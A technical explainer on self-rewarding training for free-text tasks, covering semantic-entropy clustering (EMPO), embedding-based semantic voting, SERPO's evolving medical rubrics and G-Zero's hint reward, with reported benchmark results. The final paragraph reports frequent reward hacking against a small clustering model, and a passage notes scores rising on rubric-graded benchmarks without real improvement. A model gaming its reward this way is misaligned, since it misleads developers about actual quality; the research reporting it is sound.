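A majority vote counts identical answers, but good translations of the same sentence are rarely identical. "The meeting has been postponed until Friday" and "They moved the meeting to Friday" may both translate the same German sentence, but an exact comparison would count them as different. To vote on free text, a trainer has to compare answers by meaning rather than exact wording.

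### Counting clusters of meaning

One solution is to sort the responses into clusters with the same meaning and reward each response according to the size of its cluster. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, call this method Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). If rollout $i$ belongs to cluster $c(i)$ in a group of $G$ rollouts, its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{|c(i)|}{G}$$

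The method's name refers to semantic entropy, which measures how widely the responses spread over different meanings:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c), \qquad p(c) = \frac{|c|}{G}$$

$H$ is 0 when all the responses mean the same thing. If eight responses form clusters of four, three and one, $H$ is about 0.97, and the responses in each cluster get rewards of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 respectively. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32, whereas an ordinary majority vote would give +1, −1 and −1. EMPO therefore penalizes the isolated response much more than the three responses in the second cluster.

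Training still favours the largest cluster, as in Hwang and Hwang's model of collapse. To reduce the risk of collapse, EMPO skips prompts with very high semantic entropy, because the answers are probably unreliable. It also skips prompts with very low semantic entropy, because more training could make the policy overconfident.

For mathematics, a program decides which final answers match. For other subjects, Zhang and colleagues used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to do this. Training with their method, EMPO, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for training on gold answers. But the untrained model reached 46.8% when its prompt included five worked examples. For the model with 3 billion parameters, adding worked examples to the prompt gave slightly higher accuracy than EMPO (35.3% versus 34.1%). Much of the gain from EMPO may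 therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

These questions also had short answers. Zhang and colleagues removed questions that asked for proofs or had reference answers longer than 128 characters, and they clustered only the final answers. Whole paragraphs are harder to cluster. A strict comparison would put each of eight responses in its own cluster, and a loose one would put all eight in one. Either way, all the rewards would be equal, so every advantage would be 0.

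### Scoring by average similarity

Semantic voting, from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, does not need a yes-or-no decision about whether two responses match. A small sentence embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, $v_j$, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their lists. A response's score is the sum of its similarities to the others, divided by the group size $N$:

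$$S_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(v_j, v_k)$$

The table works this out for four invented responses.

| Response | Similarity to A | to B | to C | to D | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.475 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.9 | 0.225 |

A wins because it is the most similar to the rest. D loses because it is different, and it would score the same 0.225 whether it were nonsense, the only original response or the only correct one.

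If every list is scaled to length 1 and $\bar{v}$ is the average list, the formula simplifies to $S_j = v_j \cdot \bar{v} - 1/N$. Semantic voting therefore rewards closeness to the group's average. Four copies of one sentence would each score 0.75, the maximum for a group of four, regardless of the sentence's quality.

Translation researchers already used nearly the same rule to choose a single output from a model without training it. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, as *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) sets it out, samples $M$ translations $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$ and picks the candidate

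$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} u\big(y^{(j)}, y\big)$$

Here the utility function $u$ measures how similar a candidate is to a reference translation. The model's own samples replace human references. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) points out that if $u$ is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, a candidate's expected utility is its probability. The rule then picks the most frequent sample, which is a majority vote. If $u$ is the cosine similarity of embeddings, the rule ranks the samples as semantic voting does.

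*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) explains why similarity can work where counting fails. A model may spread its probability over so many translations that their frequencies don't clearly rank them, but some can still be more similar to the rest on average. The method depends on the samples being a fair substitute for good translations. If most of them contain the same mistake, a translation with that mistake will have the highest expected utility.

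### Semantic voting on translations and summaries

Jiang and colleagues used semantic voting to build training pairs as follows:

1. The policy writes 64 responses to an input.
2. A clustering algorithm keeps the largest cluster of similar responses and discards the rest.
3. Within this cluster, the response with the highest score becomes the preferred one, and the response with the lowest score becomes the rejected one.
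4. DPO trains the policy on the pairs.

In the four-response example, the clustering step might discard D. DPO would then make A more probable relative to C, without using D. A correct outlier might therefore not be penalized directly, but it can't become the preferred response.

They tested six instruction-tuned models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish, and on summarisation of news and medical articles. As in TTRL, the models trained on the test inputs without seeing the reference answers.

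Two other ways of choosing pairs served as comparisons. In self-judging, the policy graded its own responses on a five-point scale. In confidence training, the preferred response was the one with the lowest entropy. The table gives the average BLEU score over the four translation tasks. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference.

| Model | Before training | Semantic voting | Self-judging | Confidence |
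|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 15.1 | 18.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 18.2 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.9 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3.6 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 7.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 21.9 | 22.3 | 16.4 | 10.9 |

Semantic voting was the most dependable method, though not always the best. Jiang and colleagues measured each result with one score for word overlap and one for meaning, and semantic voting raised 64 of the 66 scores. Self-judging sometimes ruined a model. On news summaries, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's word-overlap score from 20.7 to 0.1, and on Spanish it lowered the smallest Qwen model's BLEU from 20.1 to 1.9. Confidence training lowered the same Llama model's BLEU on German from 20.2 to zero.

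The model that translated best before training gained the least, about half a BLEU point. Some of the larger gains may come from better formatting, since the models had to put their final text in a marked box and the weaker ones often failed to. When Jiang and colleagues used badly formatted responses as the rejected ones, the smallest Llama model's BLEU on Spanish rose to 10.0, compared with 6.9 for ordinary semantic voting.

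To check that the votes carried information, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in every pair and trained again. Models trained on the reversed preferences did worse than those trained on the normal ones and, with a few exceptions, worse than before training. Both runs used the same texts, so training on any well-formatted text can't explain the gains. The control is weaker evidence that the votes measured quality, because training towards unusual responses could harm a model just by making its output more erratic. A third run with the pairs in random order would have been a useful control.

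The benefits partly carried over to other texts. On older translation tests not used in training, average BLEU rose from 18.6 to 20.9 for the smallest Qwen model and from 7.3 to 8.2 for the smallest Llama model, although the Llama model's French score fell from 11.0 to 9.6.

Building the pairs with semantic voting also took only 0.1% to 5% as long as with self-judging or confidence, because the embedding model is small and processes each response only once. The policy still has to generate the 64 responses.

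Using the similarity scores directly as rewards in GRPO was less successful. Average translation results were competitive but varied considerably between runs, while EMPO was much steadier. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fine ranking, in which many small differences are noise.

GRPO would make this worse, because dividing by the standard deviation turns even slight differences in similarity into full-sized updates. The results fluctuated much less when Jiang and colleagues replaced the scores with five levels, giving a 5 to the top fifth of responses, a 4 to the next fifth and so on.

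### Voting on claims in medical advice

A single similarity score works poorly for medical advice, where two responses may recommend the same treatment but give different warnings. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests two other forms of voting, using a frozen copy of the starting model to process the responses.

In the response vote, this copy summarises the main recommendation of each response in at most 15 words. A program clusters the summaries by the words they share, and responses in the largest cluster get a reward of 1. In claim consensus, the copy splits the responses into separate claims and checks which responses support each one. Let $T$ be the set of claims that at least half of the 16 rollouts support. The reward for rollout $i$ is the share of these claims that it contains:

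$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of claims in } T \text{ that rollout } i \text{ supports}}{|T|}$$

Claim consensus gives partial credit, so two responses don't have to agree on everything, but it can't reward a point that most responses leave out. Wang and colleagues give the example of a woman in late pregnancy with persistent headaches. If most responses recommend rest and fluids, the vote rewards that advice. It doesn't reward the rarer advice to have her blood pressure checked the same day, although such headaches can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication.

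### SERPO's changing rubrics

Their own method, Self-Evolving Rubric Policy Optimization (SERPO), replaces the vote with a rubric that changes during training. The rubric writer and the judge are both frozen copies of the starting model, so no stronger model or reference answer is involved. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The rubric writer produces a first set of criteria from the prompt alone. Some describe things a response should do, and others describe faults.
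2. The policy writes eight responses. For each response and criterion, the judge writes an explanation and then answers true or false. SERPO uses the probability of "true" as the mark, or one minus this probability if the criterion describes a fault.
3. SERPO stores a good, a normal and a bad response. It picks the three whose scores $s_G \ge s_N \ge s_B$ give the largest product $(s_G - s_N)(s_N - s_B)(s_G - s_B)$.
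4. On every third visit to the prompt, the rubric writer reads the stored responses and proposes up to five criteria that explain the differences between them.
5. SERPO gives more weight to criteria that separate the stored responses well, and deletes those that repeatedly fail to.
6. The weighted average of the marks becomes the reward for GRPO.

The product in step 3 favours evenly spaced scores. If four responses score 0.9, 0.8, 0.55 and 0.2, choosing 0.9, 0.55 and 0.2 gives a product of 0.086, while choosing 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.042.

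The weight of a criterion in step 5 depends on how much its marks vary and whether they follow the order of good, normal and bad:

$$d = 4\,\mathrm{Var}(z) \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{C - D}{P}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the criterion's mark on a stored response, and $P$ is the number of pairs of responses from different classes. The marks are in the expected order for $C$ of these pairs and in the reverse order for $D$. Marks of 1, 0.5 and 0 for a good, a normal and a bad response give a weight of 0.67. If all three get the same mark, the weight is 0.01, the minimum.

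This formula brings back part of the problem with voting. The current rubric determines which responses count as good, so a new criterion gains weight by agreeing with the existing criteria. A correct criterion that contradicts them gets the minimum weight and may be deleted. The same can happen to a criterion that every response fails, such as one requiring a warning that the policy never gives. These consequences follow from the formula, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often they occur.

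Two Qwen models were trained with SERPO, separately on 500 HealthBench conversations and on ResearchQA, with 30 passes through each set. GPT-5.1 then graded new responses to the same prompts using the benchmarks' official rubrics, which SERPO had not used in training.

| Training | HealthBench, 4 billion | ResearchQA, 4 billion | HealthBench, 9 billion | ResearchQA, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
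| None | 32.3 | 57.3 | 44.7 | 68.6 |
| Response vote | 34.3 | 57.9 | 53.8 | 67.4 |
| Claim consensus | 43.7 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 79.5 |
| SERPO | 49.8 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 83.2 |
| Official rubric and a larger judge | 56.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 | 90.2 |

SERPO achieved between 67% and 87% of the gain from training on the official rubrics. Claim consensus also did well, so agreement on separate claims seems to contain much more information than agreement on a short summary. But its gains did not always carry over to other medical questions. On the LLMEval-Med benchmark, claim consensus lowered the smaller model's score from 59.8 to 55.9, while SERPO raised it to 62.5.

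In the ablations, changing the rubric helped on the training benchmark. With the smaller model, a fixed rubric scored 43.5 on HealthBench, compared with 49.8 for the full method, and responses grew to 2.3 times their original length instead of 1.4 times. However, the fixed rubric did slightly better on LLMEval-Med, scoring 63.6. Replacing the judge's probabilities with true-or-false verdicts lowered the HealthBench score to 46.7. Training the judge along with the policy lowered it to 43.2, which is a reason to keep the judge frozen.

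When Wang and colleagues extended one HealthBench run from 30 passes to 45, SERPO showed no sign of collapse and its score rose by a further 3.6%. This is limited evidence, since some majority-vote runs in mathematics failed only after hundreds of steps.

The choice of grader raises a larger doubt. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy's HealthBench score could rise while judges without a rubric came to prefer the original model's answers. Wang and colleagues reported no comparison by people or by a judge without a rubric. Their best evidence that doesn't rely on rubrics is accuracy on multiple-choice questions with gold answers. SERPO raised the two models' accuracy by 0.9 and 1.5 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by 6.1 and 2.0 points on the hardest part of GPQA. These gains were much smaller than those on the graded benchmarks.

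### A reward without agreement

Is there a signal in the policy's own probabilities that doesn't depend on what most responses have in common? Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use the effect of a hint. One model, the proposer, writes a question $q$ and a short hint $h$. Another, the generator, answers the question without the hint. If this answer $a$ has $T$ tokens, the proposer's reward, apart from penalties for long hints and repeated questions, is

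$$\delta = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t}) \Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the generator's distribution and $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $a_t$. The reward is high when the hint makes the original answer much less probable. The generator then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the new answer to the old one.

A majority can't outweigh a good answer here, because the method doesn't take a vote. But nothing checks whether the hint is good, and a false hint can make a correct answer less probable. Training would then prefer the worse answer. Huang and colleagues' proof assumes that this rarely happens after filtering. They keep only the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, partly because hints with a large effect may give the answer away.

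The gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a larger Qwen model as the judge, the Llama model rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, but the Qwen model fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. In the same tests, R-Zero, a method that trains on majority votes, raised the Qwen model's mathematics scores but lowered its instruction-following scores. This comparison gives some, but not yet strong, support for using a different signal for open-ended tasks.

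### What agreement measures in free text

The clearest argument against voting is that responses can share a factual error. The problem may be worse in free text, because the similarity between two responses barely changes when a fact does. Suppose five of eight nearly identical summaries give a dose as 50 mg and three correctly give it as 5 mg. Two summaries have a similarity of 0.97 if they give the same dose and 0.95 if they don't. If each summary's score is the sum of its similarities to the other seven, divided by eight, the wrong summaries score 0.841 and the correct ones 0.836. The majority wins, but by so little that slightly more typical wording could reverse the result, making the vote depend more on wording than on the dose.

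These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments on free text counted shared factual errors. The measured evidence comes from tasks with short answers. In *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026), rollouts support each other only if they have the same final answer, and similar reasoning strengthens that support. In their analysis, a correct minority of $n$ rollouts beats a wrong majority of $m$ only if its members are more than $(m-1)/(n-1)$ times as similar to one another as the majority's members are. For 8 against 24, that factor is about 3.3, and similar reasoning alone will rarely produce so large a difference.

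One voting method gives more weight to rollouts in which the policy was confident. Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 21.7 points with this method and 20.4 with ordinary votes. But the method needs a final answer to compare, which a translation or an essay does not have.

The claim that semantic voting favors typical phrasing also rests mostly on argument, although it follows directly from the formula. Jiang and colleagues did measure how well the votes matched quality, by comparing the votes' ranking of the responses with that of MetricX, a model trained to assess translations. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.10 to 0.24. If there are no ties, the two methods agreed on which of two translations was better 55% to 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A response's score therefore depends mostly on something other than quality as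 MetricX measures it, and typical phrasing is a likely candidate.

Voting's bias toward typical answers matters less for translation than for fiction. The source text determines what a translation should mean, so an unusual version is often wrong. In fiction, voting would reward familiar plots and stock opening lines.

There is better evidence that semantic voting reduces variety. After training with it, the embeddings of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses were 11% to 21% less spread out, depending on the task. The variety of individual words hardly changed, so counting distinct words would have missed most of the loss. Jiang and colleagues suggest sampling at a higher temperature when variety matters, but high temperatures made responses less coherent in their experiments. The diversity reward in PPR-GDE does the opposite of semantic voting by giving higher rewards to responses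 further from the average.

EMPO may narrow a policy's answers too. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models many attempts at each mathematics problem, the untrained model solved about as many problems as the trained one, and sometimes more. Training on gold answers had the same effect, so rewarding agreement can't be the only cause.

Faults in the similarity model did harm in one case. With DeBERTa-v3 as the embedding model, the smallest Llama model's average BLEU fell slightly during training, from 3.6 to 3.5, while training with the usual embedding model raised it to 5.1. The choice of embedding model made almost no difference for the smallest Qwen model, whose responses were more alike to begin with. Zhang and colleagues also tried a DeBERTa model with 300 million parameters for clustering in EMPO. They report frequent reward hacking, which was no longer an obstacle after they switched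 to the larger model trained to compare answers, but they give no figures.
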